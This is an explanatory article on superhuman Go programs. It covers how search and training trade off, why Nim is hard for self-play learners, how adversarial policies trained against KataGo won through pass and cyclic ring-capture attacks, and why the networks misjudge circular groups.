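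Results against people online point to a similar level. Three bots using a slightly earlier network without search ranked 31st, 32nd and 35th on the KGS server. In a comparison by Wang and colleagues, the human players nearest to them ranked between 16th and 78th in Europe. These rankings are rough too, since people may play less seriously online, secretly get help from a program, or play a bot repeatedly until they find its weaknesses.

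A network that evaluates one position per move, or about 100 in a game, plays roughly as well as a weak professional. Most of the program's knowledge of Go must therefore be in the network before any search begins.

### How strength grows with search

A small search is enough to take the network from there to superhuman play. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, rated KataGo's December 2023 network at 3,951 with 64 visits per move, above the highest rating any human had reached, 3,877. At that setting, KataGo examines at most 6,400 positions over its 100 moves in a 200-move game.

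The 64-visit boundary is approximate. Tseng and colleagues based their estimate on the earlier figure of 2,738, so it has the same uncertainty. If that figure is 120 points too high, KataGo with 64 visits falls just below the human record, though doubling the search would probably make up the difference. Wang and colleagues put superhuman play at more than 128 visits for the 2022 network.

The table below shows how the 2022 network's rating rises with more search. The last rating follows from an estimate by Tseng and colleagues, and the others come from Wang and colleagues.

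| Visits per move | Estimated Elo | Average gain per doubling since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 2,738 | |
| 8 | 3,063 | 108 |
| 512 | 4,500 | 240 |
| 4,096 | 5,124 | 208 |

Wang and colleagues found that Elo grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of visits, for both weak and strong networks. So going from 500 to 1,000 visits helps about as much as going from 5,000 to 10,000, although the second step takes ten times as much extra computation.

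With 64 visits and around 250 legal moves, the search can't try every move once. The policy network picks out a few good candidates, and the search follows these several moves ahead. This helps because later positions are often easier to judge. If a move loses a group five moves later, the network may misjudge the position at first but evaluate it correctly once the search has played out those five moves.

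A program with a better network can play equally well with much less search. Tseng and colleagues trained the early transformer program that fell just short of superhuman strength at 32,768 visits, using far less computation than was used to train KataGo. Their program needed 65,536 visits per move to reach a rating of 3,974. KataGo's December 2023 network reached about the same rating with 64 visits, about a thousandth as many.

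### Trading training for search

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured how training and search can substitute for each other in Hex. Jones used the AlphaZero method to train about 200 networks on boards from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9, and saved 2,800 versions of them during training. Hex was convenient because the program MoHex plays it perfectly on boards up to 9 by 9, which provided a fixed standard that Go lacks.

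On the 9 by 9 board, ten times as much training could replace about 15 times as much search. A program that needed 300 visits per move to reach a certain strength would need only about 20 after ten times as much training. More training can keep reducing the search in this way until it is down to a single position.

Jones had expected search to take much less compute than training, and was surprised that the two traded off so evenly. Jones suggests this is because a search has to improve the choice in only one position, while training has to improve play across all the positions a program might meet. However, training is done once, while the program has to search again on every move.

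Within the range where training still helped, ten times as much computation added about 500 Elo points, and a program with twice its opponent's computation won about two-thirds of the games. Jones points out that a simple game gives the same result. Each player draws one random number for each unit of computation they have, and the highest number wins. If one player draws 200 numbers and the other draws 100, the first player has a 200/300 chance of holding the highest. The match may be a coincidence, as Jones says, but it would make sense if more computation gave a player more strategies to choose from.

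Neumann and Gros found similar growth in strength in Connect Four and Pentago, according to *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), so the pattern isn't limited to Hex.

Jones's results also show that the number of positions is a poor measure of the work needed. Going from an 8 by 8 board to a 9 by 9 board adds 17 points, which multiplies the number of ways to fill the board by 3^17, or about 129 million, but the training computation needed for perfect play increased only sevenfold. From 3 by 3 to 9 by 9, the number of ways to fill the board grows by a factor of about 2 × 10^34, and the computation by a factor of about 118,000.

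"Perfect play" here means matching MoHex in test games, which doesn't prove that the network would answer every possible move correctly. If the computation needed kept growing sevenfold with each step up to 19 by 19, perfect play there would take 280 million times as much as on 9 by 9.

### A network in place of a table

The simplest way to store perfect knowledge of Go would be a table with one entry for each position. Even if each entry used only one bit, to record whether the player to move can win, the table would need 2.08 × 10^170 bits. Lloyd estimates that all the matter in the observable universe could store only about 10^90 bits.

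KataGo's 2022 network has 46.6 million weights, according to Tseng and colleagues. At four bytes each, they take up about 190 megabytes, or one bit for every 10^161 positions.

A program containing only the rules and minimax could fit into a few kilobytes. It could in principle calculate the exact value of every position, but it would never finish. The network instead returns an estimate, usually a good one, after about 33 billion arithmetic operations, according to Wang and colleagues' measurements. A modern graphics processor can do that many in a small fraction of a second.

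This can work only because the values of Go positions follow patterns. If a coin toss decided the winner of each position instead, a network could memorise some of the results, but it would be right only half the time on new positions, however long it trained.

One such pattern is that much of Go is local. The living corner group of six stones and two eyes covers only eight points and is safe whatever is on the other 353. There are 3^353, or about 10^168, ways to colour those other points, and what a network learns from recognising this one shape applies to all of them.

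A convolutional network applies the same weights at every point of the board, so what it learns about a shape in one place carries over to the rest. The 2022 network computes 256 values for each point. A layer that combines the values in each 3 by 3 area needs 3 × 3 × 256 × 256 weights, or about 590,000. A layer with a separate weight for every pair of values on the whole board would need 8.5 billion.

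Symmetry helps much less, since it cuts the number of positions only by a factor of about 16. KataGo's network doesn't produce exactly equivalent outputs for mirror images, and by default the program averages its move probabilities over the rotated and mirrored versions of a position.

More importantly, similar positions usually have similar values. Moving a stone by one point inside a settled area rarely changes who wins, so the network can estimate the value of a new position from what it has learned about similar ones. Sometimes a small difference does matter, as when one stone takes a group's last liberty and turns a won game into a lost one. Strong programs rely on search to catch many of these cases.

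The network also doesn't need to be accurate in every position. Most legal positions look like a random scatter of stones, with roughly a third of the points black, a third white and a third empty, and good players never reach them. *Impartial Games* (Zhou and Riis, 2022) calls a player a "champion" if they get the best possible result from the normal starting position, and an "expert" if they find the best move in every position that can arise. A champion can steer the game towards familiar positions. Go programs are trained to be champions, though nobody has shown that any of them meets the strict definition on the full board.

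KataGo's 2022 network gains more than 2,000 Elo points from searching, which is evidence that the compression loses information. If the network gave the exact value of every position, the program could evaluate the position after each legal move and pick the best, and searching further would not help. Some errors survive even very long searches, including the misjudgments of circular groups that attackers exploit.

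### When a wrong guess gives no information

A combination lock shows how much patterns like these help. A lock with four wheels, each numbered from 0 to 9, has 10,000 settings. If it gives no sign until all four digits are right, a thief needs about 5,000 tries on average. If each wheel clicks at its correct digit, the thief can set the wheels one at a time and needs at most 40 tries, even though the lock still has 10,000 settings.

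A well-designed secret key is like the lock that doesn't click, because a wrong guess rules out only that one key. With N possible keys, an attacker who can only guess needs about N/2 tries on average, or about 1.7 × 10^38 for a 128-bit key.

A quantum computer could do better with an algorithm that Lov Grover published in 1996. The algorithm starts with all keys equally likely, each with an amplitude of 1/√N. (In quantum mechanics, the probability of an outcome is the square of its amplitude.) Each round tests all the keys in superposition and raises the amplitude of the right key by about 2/√N at first. After roughly 0.79 × √N rounds, a measurement gives the right key almost certainly. Computer scientists have proved that no quantum algorithm can do substantially better when the problem has no structure.

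KataGo needs 64 visits per move to play better than any human because each evaluation helps to show which moves are worth examining further. When guessing a 566-bit key, which has about as many possible values as Go has legal positions, a wrong guess doesn't help narrow the search, so finding the key would take about 10^170 tries, or about 10^85 rounds of Grover's algorithm. KataGo's task is also easier because a key with one wrong bit is useless, while a move slightly worse than the best may lose only a point and still be enough to win the game.

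### A small game that is hard to learn

Patterns help a learning program only if it can find them. Nim is played with heaps of counters. Two players take turns removing one or more counters from any one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins.

To find the winning move, write the heap sizes in binary and count the 1s in each column. With heaps of 3, 4 and 5, this gives

```
             4s  2s  1s
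heap of 3     0   1   1
heap of 4     1   0   0
heap of 5     1   0   1
number of 1s  2   1   2
```

The 2s column has an odd number of 1s. A player wins by leaving an even number of 1s in every column, which here requires taking two counters from the heap of 3. That leaves heaps of 1, 4 and 5.

The opponent can't keep all the columns even, because any move changes at least one binary digit in a single heap and so makes at least one column odd. The first player can then always make all the columns even again. Each move removes counters, so the game must end, and the player who keeps making the columns even takes the last counter.

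The winner in Nim depends on parity, meaning whether certain counts are odd or even, so similar positions give a program little help in estimating a position's value. For example, heaps of 3, 4 and 5 are a win for the player to move, but heaps of 3, 6 and 5 are a loss. If one of three heaps is hidden and equally likely to contain any number from 0 to 7, the player to move has a losing position with probability 1/8 whatever the other two contain, so seeing those two doesn't help predict the winner. Zhou and Riis point out that seeing part of a Go board usually does help.

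Zhou and Riis trained an AlphaZero-style program on Nim with five, six and seven heaps. They started with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 counters, and added one of 11 and then one of 13 for the larger games. They compared the value network's predictions with the known winners:

| Heaps | Positions | Value network's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | about 90% |
| 6 | 46,080 | over 60% |
| 7 | 645,120 | about 50%, the same as guessing |

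The policy network also did little better than random choice with seven heaps. The starting position has three winning moves, but the search hadn't found any of them after more than four million simulations, over six times the number of positions in the game. A program that worked through every position once and stored the results would have solved the game.

Part of the explanation may be the feedback loop of self-play. Early games are full of mistakes, which give many positions the wrong result as their training label. A network learning Go can average over many similar positions, but in Nim neighbouring positions often have opposite values. Zhou and Riis cite their earlier finding that even a modest share of wrong labels can leave a network that is learning parity no better than guessing.

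Zhou and Riis ran two further experiments on five heaps to test whether parity was the cause. When they replaced the network with a lookup table, the program chose winning moves about twice as accurately, though its estimates of who would win were no better than the network's. They also changed the rules so that each player could take counters only from their own heaps. This removed parity, and the network learned the best strategy within ten rounds of training. But that strategy is to take one counter at a time, so the changed game is much easier in other ways too.

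These experiments don't prove that AlphaZero-style training can't learn Nim. Zhou and Riis say they didn't try every reasonable network and setting. Their search also used a low exploration constant of 0.25, which makes it harder to correct a network that gives a bad move a high probability. In one five-heap position, the network gave a losing move a probability of 97.4%, and the search didn't find the only winning move in four million simulations.

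Later work suggests that the rule is harder to learn than to represent. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026) describes a network that plays Nim with three heaps of up to seven counters, and whose weights were constructed directly instead of trained. A complete check of the game tree confirmed that the network never loses from any of the 448 winning positions.

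But networks are limited in what they can represent. In *Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games*, Riis (2024) proves that networks in one restricted class, with a fixed number of layers and tight limits on their weights, can't compute parity for inputs of every size. The proof doesn't cover ordinary networks. Zhou and Riis's network, for example, reads its input in sequence, so in principle it could track whether each column is odd or even as it reads.

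Riis also found that a small change to the input can make Nim much easier to learn. He trained networks on a million positions with 20 heaps of up to 15 counters, each labelled with the correct moves. A network given only the current position chose a winning move about 8% of the time, while one also given the previous position did so almost every time.

The extra position helps because in Riis's data it always had an even number of 1s in every binary column. Suppose the heaps are 1, 4 and 5, and the opponent reduces the 5 to 2. In binary, 101 becomes 010, so all three digits change and all three columns become odd. The network can compute this from the one heap that changed, without counting the others. It can then make every column even again by changing all three digits of the 4, which turns 100 into 011, or 3.

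This was a single training run with the correct answers supplied. Riis has not shown that a program could learn the same thing from its own games, where the previous position often wouldn't be balanced.

Nim with 142 heaps of up to 15 counters has more positions than Go, but a patient person who knows the rule could play it perfectly with pencil and paper. Yet Zhou and Riis's program failed to learn a version with fewer than a million positions, while KataGo plays Go better than any human after examining a few thousand positions per game. How hard a game is to play well therefore depends on whether the player has a rule, or a good enough estimate, for telling strong moves from weak ones, rather than on the number of possible positions.

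## How did weak programs learn to beat superhuman ones?

KataGo can play well after examining very few positions because its network usually evaluates them correctly. Its rating reflects results against ordinary opponents, who have no reason to steer the game towards positions the network gets wrong. In 2022 two groups of researchers reported that they had trained programs to steer games towards those positions.

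### Exploitability

Game theorists call this kind of weakness exploitability. It is the gap between what the best possible opponent gains against a player and what that opponent would get against perfect play:

`exploitability of π = (highest u(σ, π) over all σ) − v`

Here π is the player's strategy, σ is any opponent strategy, and u(σ, π) is the opponent's average result when σ plays against π. The last term, v, is the opponent's average result when both sides play perfectly.

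A rock-paper-scissors player might choose rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An opponent who always plays paper wins half the games and loses a quarter, which averages 0.25 per game if a win counts as 1, a tie as 0 and a loss as −1. Perfect play, which means choosing all three equally often at random, holds every opponent to an average of 0, so the player's exploitability is 0.25. But an opponent who has only tried rock wins a quarter of the games and loses a quarter, and would see no sign of a weakness.

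Attacks on Go programs have the same limitation. Nobody can try every strategy on a 19 by 19 board, so researchers train one attacker and count its wins. If it wins 97% of its games, playing each colour equally often, the best possible attacker must win at least 97% too. Counting a win as 1 and a loss as 0, each side would average 0.5 if both played perfectly, so the program's exploitability is at least 0.47 out of a maximum of 0.5. A failed attack is very little evidence that the program is secure, because a different attacker might succeed.

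High exploitability is unsurprising in itself, because KataGo doesn't play perfectly. A perfect opponent could punish its mistakes, and a program trained for much longer could presumably beat it too. Wang and colleagues wanted to show that an attacker could win with little training compute and without being good at Go, so they also measured the compute used to train the attacker and tested it against people.

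Earlier methods of estimating exploitability in poker relied on knowledge of the game. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Bard and colleagues (2022) replaced that knowledge with a trained network and a search that uses the opponent's own strategy. In Go, they attacked a replica of AlphaZero. Wang and colleagues report that the attacker won 90% of its games when the replica played without search and 65% when the replica used 800 visits per move.

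The replica's strength is unclear because it is proprietary and had never played against people. Wang and colleagues compared it indirectly with opponents of known strength, and their estimates ranged from the world's top 300 to slightly superhuman.

### Training the attacker

Wang and colleagues attacked KataGo, the strongest program that anyone could download. The project grew out of a board position that one of them, Michael Dennis, had helped develop. A beginner could win it as Black by connecting two separate groups whenever White plays between them, and otherwise connecting any other two. Yet when KataGo played both sides, Black lost 40% of the games. No ordinary game would lead to that position, so the researchers looked for an opponent that could use only legal moves to reach a position KataGo would misjudge.

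They trained this opponent, the adversary, against a fixed copy of KataGo, the victim. The adversary could feed any position to KataGo's network and use the outputs, as anyone who can run a copy of the program can. It couldn't read the network's weights, so it started from random weights instead of a copy of KataGo's. Its network was so small that evaluating a position took about a fiftieth as much computation as with KataGo's.

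In self-play, a program learns from both sides' moves. The adversary learned only from its own, because its purpose was to beat KataGo, not to imitate it. It also needed a different tree search, because an ordinary one treats the opponent as choosing moves the way the program itself does. On KataGo's turns, the adversary's search instead ran KataGo's policy network and picked a reply at random according to the network's probabilities.

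Suppose the adversary is considering a trap with only one way out. If KataGo finds the saving reply, the adversary has a 1% chance of winning. After any other reply it has a 99% chance. A search that assumes good replies would settle near 1% and reject the trap. But if KataGo's network gives the saving reply a probability of only 2%, the adversary's search arrives at

`0.02 × 1% + 0.98 × 99% ≈ 97%`

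and chooses the trap. AlphaGo's pointless threats against Lee Sedol also came from averaging over bad replies, but Lee was unlikely to play those replies. KataGo's network really does choose the moves in the adversary's calculation.

The calculation is less accurate when KataGo searches, because the search finds some replies that the network misses. Wang and colleagues also built a version that simulates KataGo's whole search at each of these points. This multiplies the computation by KataGo's number of visits, so simulating a 4,096-visit KataGo within a 600-visit search could take about 2.5 million visits per move. They used the faster version for most experiments.

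An untrained network loses almost every game against a strong opponent, which makes it hard to learn what works. The researchers therefore first trained the adversary against old, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to a stronger one whenever the adversary won more than half its games. KataGo's training targets for ownership and score also helped, because a network can learn from them even in games it loses.

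In the longer of the two main training runs, the adversary worked through 11 KataGo networks in this way. The researchers then let the last network search with 2 visits per move, then 4, then 8, and eventually 131,072. The adversary had to win 75% of its games before each increase.

### The pass attack

The first adversary got KataGo to pass while stray stones still kept KataGo's territory from counting under Tromp–Taylor scoring. It won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo without search. Training it took 20.4 GPU-days, about 0.13% of the computation used to train that KataGo network.

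KataGo's network badly misjudged these games. In a sample of 250, the network always put KataGo's chance of winning above 99.5% after its last move, and on average it predicted a win by 134.5 points. KataGo won only the three games in which it didn't pass.

A little search was enough to stop the attack. With 8 visits per move KataGo lost only 15% of its games, though the adversary still won 88% when its own search simulated KataGo's. With 32 visits KataGo was safe from it. As FAR AI's *Pass attack* explains, the researchers then blocked this trick so that later adversaries wouldn't get stuck on it. (FAR AI is a research organisation where several of them worked.)

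The attack also drew the objection that it only exploited the scoring rules. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Adversarial policies beat professional level Go AIs* argued that KataGo would have won under the rules people use, but later added that the matter was less clear-cut than it had first seemed. Wang and colleagues answered the objection best by blocking the trick and attacking again, so that the result didn't depend on the scoring dispute.

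The researchers changed KataGo's code so that it could pass only when it had no legal moves outside its own pass-alive territory. This hardly affected its strength. The modified program won 456 of 1,000 games against the original when neither used search, and 461 of 1,000 when both used 2,048 visits. The first adversary lost all 1,000 games it played against the modified program.

The change did create a new weakness. In a seki, where whoever fills a shared liberty first loses their stones, a player with nothing else to do should pass. The modified KataGo wasn't allowed to, so it sometimes filled the liberty and lost the group. In one experiment an adversary learned to win this way, but it lost to the original KataGo. Wang and colleagues tested their main attack against both versions to make sure it didn't depend on the change.

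### Capturing a ring

The second main adversary went through several methods during training. Around 220 million training steps, it got KataGo to build large groups with few liberties. It started ko fights around these groups and left many single stones that KataGo could capture. KataGo would often fill one of its own last two liberties to connect two groups, and then lose everything.

This worked well against KataGo without search, but almost never worked when KataGo used 4,096 visits. It was also less effective against a very early and much weaker KataGo network. That network made many unnecessary defensive moves, as human beginners do, some of which happened to save the group.

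From around 270 million steps, the adversary mostly won by capturing a ring of stones. This is the cyclic attack. Here is a simplified example from the middle of a larger board, with black stones (X) as the ring:

```
7  O O O O O O O
6  O X X X X X O
5  O X O O . X O
4  O X O . O X .
3  O X O O O X O
2  O X X X X X O
1  O O O O O O O
   A B C D E F G
```

The 16 black stones form one group that loops around and connects to itself. It has two liberties, E5 on the inside and G4 on the outside. If the outer white stones are safe, the point to the right of G4 is empty, and it is Black's turn, Black can play G4 and start to break out.

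If White plays G4 first, the ring's only remaining liberty is E5. Black can't save the ring by playing there, because that would fill its last liberty while the white group inside still has one at D4. White then plays E5 and captures all 16 stones. In real games the ring is often larger and the white stones around it leave more gaps, so KataGo has many chances to save the ring.

Kellin Pelrine, a co-author of the study and a 6-dan amateur, goes through one such game in FAR AI's *Game analysis*. The version of KataGo that can't pass early plays Black and uses 1,600 visits per move. The adversary opens poorly, and by move 9 KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 90%. A strong human would also have a large advantage from that position.

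At move 20 the adversary starts to build a small square group that is dead by normal standards. Elsewhere it plays mostly on the second and third lines from the edge, which leaves the centre to KataGo. Pelrine suspects this helps later, because KataGo is already so strong in the centre that it often doesn't respond to moves there.

At move 74 the adversary starts using the dead stones as part of an encirclement. Over more than 100 moves, it leads KataGo into forming a ring in the top left and surrounds that ring. Until move 189 KataGo could still save the ring and win easily, with moves that even someone with a few months' experience might find. Instead it plays elsewhere, and move 189 seals the ring in. The game goes on for another 109 moves, and the adversary wins by 83.5 points.

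In most games KataGo's estimate of its winning chances stays above 99% until shortly before the capture, sometimes until one move before. In a second game, with 4,096 visits, the estimate instead swings back and forth during a ko fight:

| Move | KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 248 | 91% |
| 250 | under 1% |
| 254 | over 99% |
| 266 | under 1% |
| 268 | 99% |
| 272 | under 1% |

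The adversary captured the group on move 273. Its own estimates usually change much more slowly and are less extreme.

The attack needs room for a ring, and the adversary doesn't win with it on boards smaller than 12 by 12. It also tends to end in a large win or a large loss. FAR AI's *Cyclic attack* shows ten games against KataGo with 4,096 visits. The adversary won eight of them, seven by more than 100 points, and lost the other two by more than 150.

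Simple tricks don't get the same results. Wang and colleagues tried playing random moves around the edge, filling the board in a spiral, playing completely at random, and mirroring KataGo's moves. None of these worked well against the version of KataGo that couldn't pass early, even when KataGo played without search.

### How much search helps KataGo

The cyclic adversary used 600 visits per move and won most of its games even when KataGo searched far more:

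| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 82% | 50 |
| 10,000,000 | 72% | 50 |

The adversary played these games against the original KataGo, which had no restriction on passing. Against the modified version, it won 100% of games when KataGo played without search and 95.7% when KataGo used 4,096 visits, so the restriction made little difference.

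More search clearly helps KataGo, since the fall from 97.3% to 82% is too large to be chance. The further fall to 72% is less certain, because with 50 games each figure could be off by more than 10 percentage points. KataGo also ran its largest searches on 1,024 parallel threads to finish the games in a reasonable time, and more threads tend to weaken it at a given number of visits. Even so, 10 million visits is far more than anyone uses in practice, and would take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

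Training the cyclic adversary took about 2,223 GPU-days, or 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. Much of that computation went into KataGo's searches during the later games. The adversary played about a million training games, less than 2% as many as KataGo. An earlier version, trained with 7.6% as much computation as KataGo, won 94% of its games against the modified program at 4,096 visits.

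To see whether more search would help, Pelrine picked ten games KataGo had lost and found the last position in each that it could still have won. KataGo had chosen a losing move in all ten positions with 1,600 visits. It found a winning move in two of them with 5,000 visits and in eight with 500,000.

The final adversary sets traps that are harder to see. In 25 games that it won against KataGo using 10 million visits, KataGo's last chance to avoid the capture came an average of 8.4 moves beforehand. For an earlier adversary playing against KataGo with 1,600 visits, the average was 6.4. Pelrine also picked five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits. When the researchers gave KataGo a billion visits for each position, it still chose a losing move in all five.

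The adversary's win rates also understate what a better attacker could do. The adversary lost nine of its 50 games against KataGo with a million visits, but in five of those losses it had reached a winning position and then made a mistake. When Wang and colleagues replayed these five positions using the search that simulates KataGo's own, the adversary found the right move in all of them. In three, simulating 100 of KataGo's visits was enough. Giving the adversary more than 600 visits didn't help, which suggests its success depends on predicting KataGo's replies rather than reading far ahead.

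### Who beats whom

The adversary that beats KataGo still plays Go poorly. Tony Wang, the study's first author and a Go novice, beat it by 36.5 and 65.5 points in two games, according to FAR AI's *Human games*. He beat the pass adversary by more than 250 points in each of two games.

The researchers also put the cyclic adversary on the KGS server for a month. It played over 2,300 games and ended up ranked around 17 kyu, which is a beginner's level. (Kyu grades count down to 1 as players improve, and dan grades follow.)

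The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats the strongest humans, and amateurs beat the adversary. Game theorists call such results non-transitive, and rock-paper-scissors is the standard example. This pattern is good evidence that the adversary exploits a specific weakness in KataGo, because a program that beat KataGo by playing better Go would also beat amateurs.

The adversary was at a disadvantage against people because its search used KataGo's network to predict its opponent's replies. A better model of human players might have helped a little, but Wang and colleagues doubt it would have changed the results. Their adversaries often did worse even against other versions of KataGo. The pass adversary, for example, won almost every game against the newest network but only about 22% of games against an older one.

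Wang and colleagues' result shows that a strong Go program can lose to a weak one trained to beat it. Circles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, were already known among weak players, but Czarnecki and colleagues had argued in 2020 that they become less important in games like Go as the players get stronger. Their argument may well hold when strong programs play each other.

### Other programs, and people

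Wang and colleagues next tried the cyclic adversary, without further training, on two other programs that they expected to be superhuman at the settings used. The adversary won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero, which used up to 40,000 visits per move, and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo, which used 80,000. These rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat such programs. The adversary was also at a disadvantage because its search still predicted KataGo's moves instead of its opponent's.

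People can adapt to a new opponent more easily. Pelrine studied the adversary's games and then used the strategy himself, without any help from a computer while playing. He describes it as three steps:

1. Set up a group and get the program to surround it, which creates the ring.
2. Surround the ring.
3. Make sure of the capture before the program defends.

The attacker also has to hold enough of the rest of the board throughout for the capture to decide the game. In one game against KataGo with 100,000 visits, Pelrine had the inner group in place by move 36 and surrounded the ring by move 122. KataGo resigned at move 210.

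On KGS he won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a KataGo-based bot and the strongest available there at the time. He also captured the ring in the game he lost, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win. He beat Leela Zero when it used 100,000 visits, and won six of nine games against it at 4,096.

Pelrine then gave JBXKata005 a head start of three, five and finally nine handicap stones, and won each time. Wang and colleagues write that a human professional with a nine-stone head start would win virtually every game against any opponent, human or computer.

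Pelrine probably would not have found the strategy alone, although news reports presented his win as a human victory over AI. FAR AI's program had played over a million games against KataGo to find it, according to PC Gamer's *A human has beat an AI in possibly the most complex board*. Once the strategy was public, others could use it, and people beat ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai in the same way. In *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, a forum thread started by RobertJasiek, another poster mentions a 5-kyu amateur who had reported using the attack successfully about two months before.

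KataGo's developer, David Wu, writes in the same thread that he already knew programs misjudged rings. He had tested Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo around 2020 or 2021 and found the same error in both. But rings are very rare in normal play, and nobody seems to have known that an opponent could produce them game after game. Wu added ring positions to KataGo's training in December 2022, which largely stopped this adversary until Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further.

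## Why do the programs misjudge circular groups?

During the attack, KataGo usually puts its chance of winning above 99% until shortly before it loses the ring. Wang and colleagues scored its estimates with a penalty for misplaced confidence. An estimate of 50% gets a penalty of 0.69 whoever wins, while an estimate of 99% gets 0.01 if KataGo wins and 4.6 if it loses. In games that the adversary won, KataGo's penalty stayed above its usual level in self-play for most of the game, and came close to that level only 40 to 50 moves before the end. Even a superhuman search, at 4,096 visits per move, had not corrected the network's error.

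### What changes when the ring is broken

In the comments on the LessWrong post *Go has been un-solved*, Wu reports editing many positions from the attack by hand. When he broke the ring but kept the group inside it surrounded, KataGo judged the position correctly. It made no difference whether the ring's liberties lay outside it or between the ring and the inner group. Wu was replying to a reader who doubted that the ring shape alone could explain the errors, since KataGo solves other problems in which a group has liberties on the inside.

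Wang and colleagues used similar edits to see how the network's channels (the values each layer computes for every point) respond to rings. They made pairs of positions, one with a closed ring and one without, by recolouring one or two stones or moving a stone by one point. The edits didn't change which groups would live, the best move or who was ahead, but many versions of KataGo's network evaluated the two positions very differently.

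At layer 26 of about 40, two or three channels differed across the whole board between the closed ring and the broken one. No earlier layer showed a comparable difference. The same channels stood out when the researchers gave one ring position to both the 2022 network and a later one that had trained on rings.

They also moved a stone in a position where the ring was already broken, and this time the channels showed nothing unusual. When the ring was closed but safe, the channels still reacted, though more weakly.

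This is good evidence that the channels are linked to rings, but not that they cause the misjudgement. The two networks already differ noticeably several layers earlier, so the error may start there and only become obvious at layer 26. Testing for a cause would require changing the channels directly and checking whether KataGo's estimate became correct, which Wang and colleagues suggest as future work. Their comparison also covers only a few positions and doesn't show what the network is calculating.

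### Counting the same liberties again

Wu has proposed an explanation based on how a network might count a group's liberties. Each point in a convolutional layer receives information only from its immediate neighbours, so the network could count by passing running totals from stone to stone. Each stone would add its own liberties to the total arriving from the left and pass the result to the right, and do the same in the other direction.

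Here is how that works for a row of five stones, if each liberty touches only one of them:

| Stone | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own liberties | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Total arriving from the left | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Total arriving from the right | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Sum | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The method gives the correct count, four, at every stone because the counting stops at the ends of the row. It also works for a group with branches, as long as no branch leads back to the start.

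Because a ring has no ends, the liberty totals passed from stone to stone can go all the way round and be counted again. In a ring of 16 stones with two liberties, a stone with no liberties of its own receives a count of two from each direction after 16 steps, giving a total of four. After 32 steps, its total is eight. To avoid this, the network would have to track which stones each total had already passed, which is harder to learn and uses more of its capacity. Small rings, such as the stones around a single eye, are not a problem because they fit within the reach of a few layers and appear in many games.

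KataGo receives liberty counts as input, but its network still has to work out how many moves the opponent would really need to capture a group. In his comments on *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, a study of Leela Zero's network, Wu points out that strong players care more about this number than about the liberty count. A group with two liberties may take three moves to capture if the opponent has to connect some stones first.

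Wu also found the same error with eyes, which may better explain KataGo's confidence. If the network counts a ring's only eye twice, the ring appears to have two. In the training games, groups with two eyes almost always live, whatever surrounds them. A group with many liberties is less certain to live, because the stones surrounding it may be alive.

In early 2023 Wu was more than 70% confident that this account was broadly right. Nobody has yet found such a counting procedure inside a network. In a later interview, Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, he says people still aren't entirely sure of the cause.

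The interview describes another rule of thumb that fails on rings. If the opponent holds at least two of the four points diagonally next to an eye, the eye is usually false, meaning that its owner may have to fill it to connect the stones on either side. In a ring, those stones are already connected the other way round, so the eye can stay open. Players call a group that lives like this a two-headed dragon. The double counting explains KataGo's error in the attack much better than this rule does, because KataGo treats a dying ring as safe, while the rule would make a living ring look dead.

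### Why self-play didn't correct the error

A wrong method can survive training if it rarely gives a wrong answer. Wu estimates that large rings whose safety is in doubt occur in fewer than one in 1,000 ordinary games. In professional play, a notable case comes up only every few years. Wu adds in the forum thread *Ars Technica article about go* that many of these rings are alive anyway, so a network that overcounts their liberties or eyes still gets the right answer by luck.

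Suppose circular groups matter in one game in 1,000 and the network misjudges them in half of those games. Learning the harder method would then improve its predictions in only one game in 2,000. Training adjusts the network to reduce its average error, and almost any other improvement would reduce that error more.

Self-play can reinforce the mistake because both players share it. When a ring is vulnerable, the opponent also rates it as safe and doesn't attack, so the game becomes another training example of a ring that survived.

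Wu's experiment supports this explanation. He started a few tenths of a percent of KataGo's self-play games with rings on the board, and within two months the network's predictions for many such positions had changed dramatically.

### Why search misses the capture

A tree search averages the network's estimates over many positions, which helps when the network overestimates some and underestimates others. During the attack, however, almost every position in the tree contains the same ring, and the network makes the same error each time, so a thousand wrong estimates of 99% still average to 99%. To correct the error, the search has to reach positions in which the ring's capture is obvious or has already happened.

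KataGo's search rarely reaches the capture of a circular group, because a network that rates the group as safe also tends to give a low probability to the moves that attack it. Suppose the capture takes three more moves by the adversary, and each gets 2% of the visits to the position before it. Even if KataGo's replies didn't divide the visits further, only one visit in 125,000 would reach the capture. A search with 4,096 visits would probably miss it, while one with 10 million would reach it about 80 times. If the capture took four moves, the larger search would reach it only once or twice. In practice the shares change as the search evaluates more positions, but each extra move makes the capture much harder to find.

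Wang and colleagues tested six positions in which the capture came just three moves after KataGo's decisive mistake. With 5,000 visits, KataGo chose the wrong move in all six. It found the right move in two of them with 50,000 visits and in five with 500,000. In the last position, it failed with a million visits and succeeded with 2.5 million.

### Changing the network

If convolution were the cause, a different kind of network should cope better. Tseng and colleagues tested this with their transformer program, which they had trained only on games it played against itself. Earlier transformer Go programs had learned from the games of people or convolutional programs, so they might have picked up the same mistakes.

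The transformer still misjudged circular groups. An adversary that trained further against it won 78% of games when the transformer used 65,536 visits per move, an estimated slightly superhuman level. Even the original adversary, trained only against KataGo, won 2.5% of games when the transformer used 512 visits per move.

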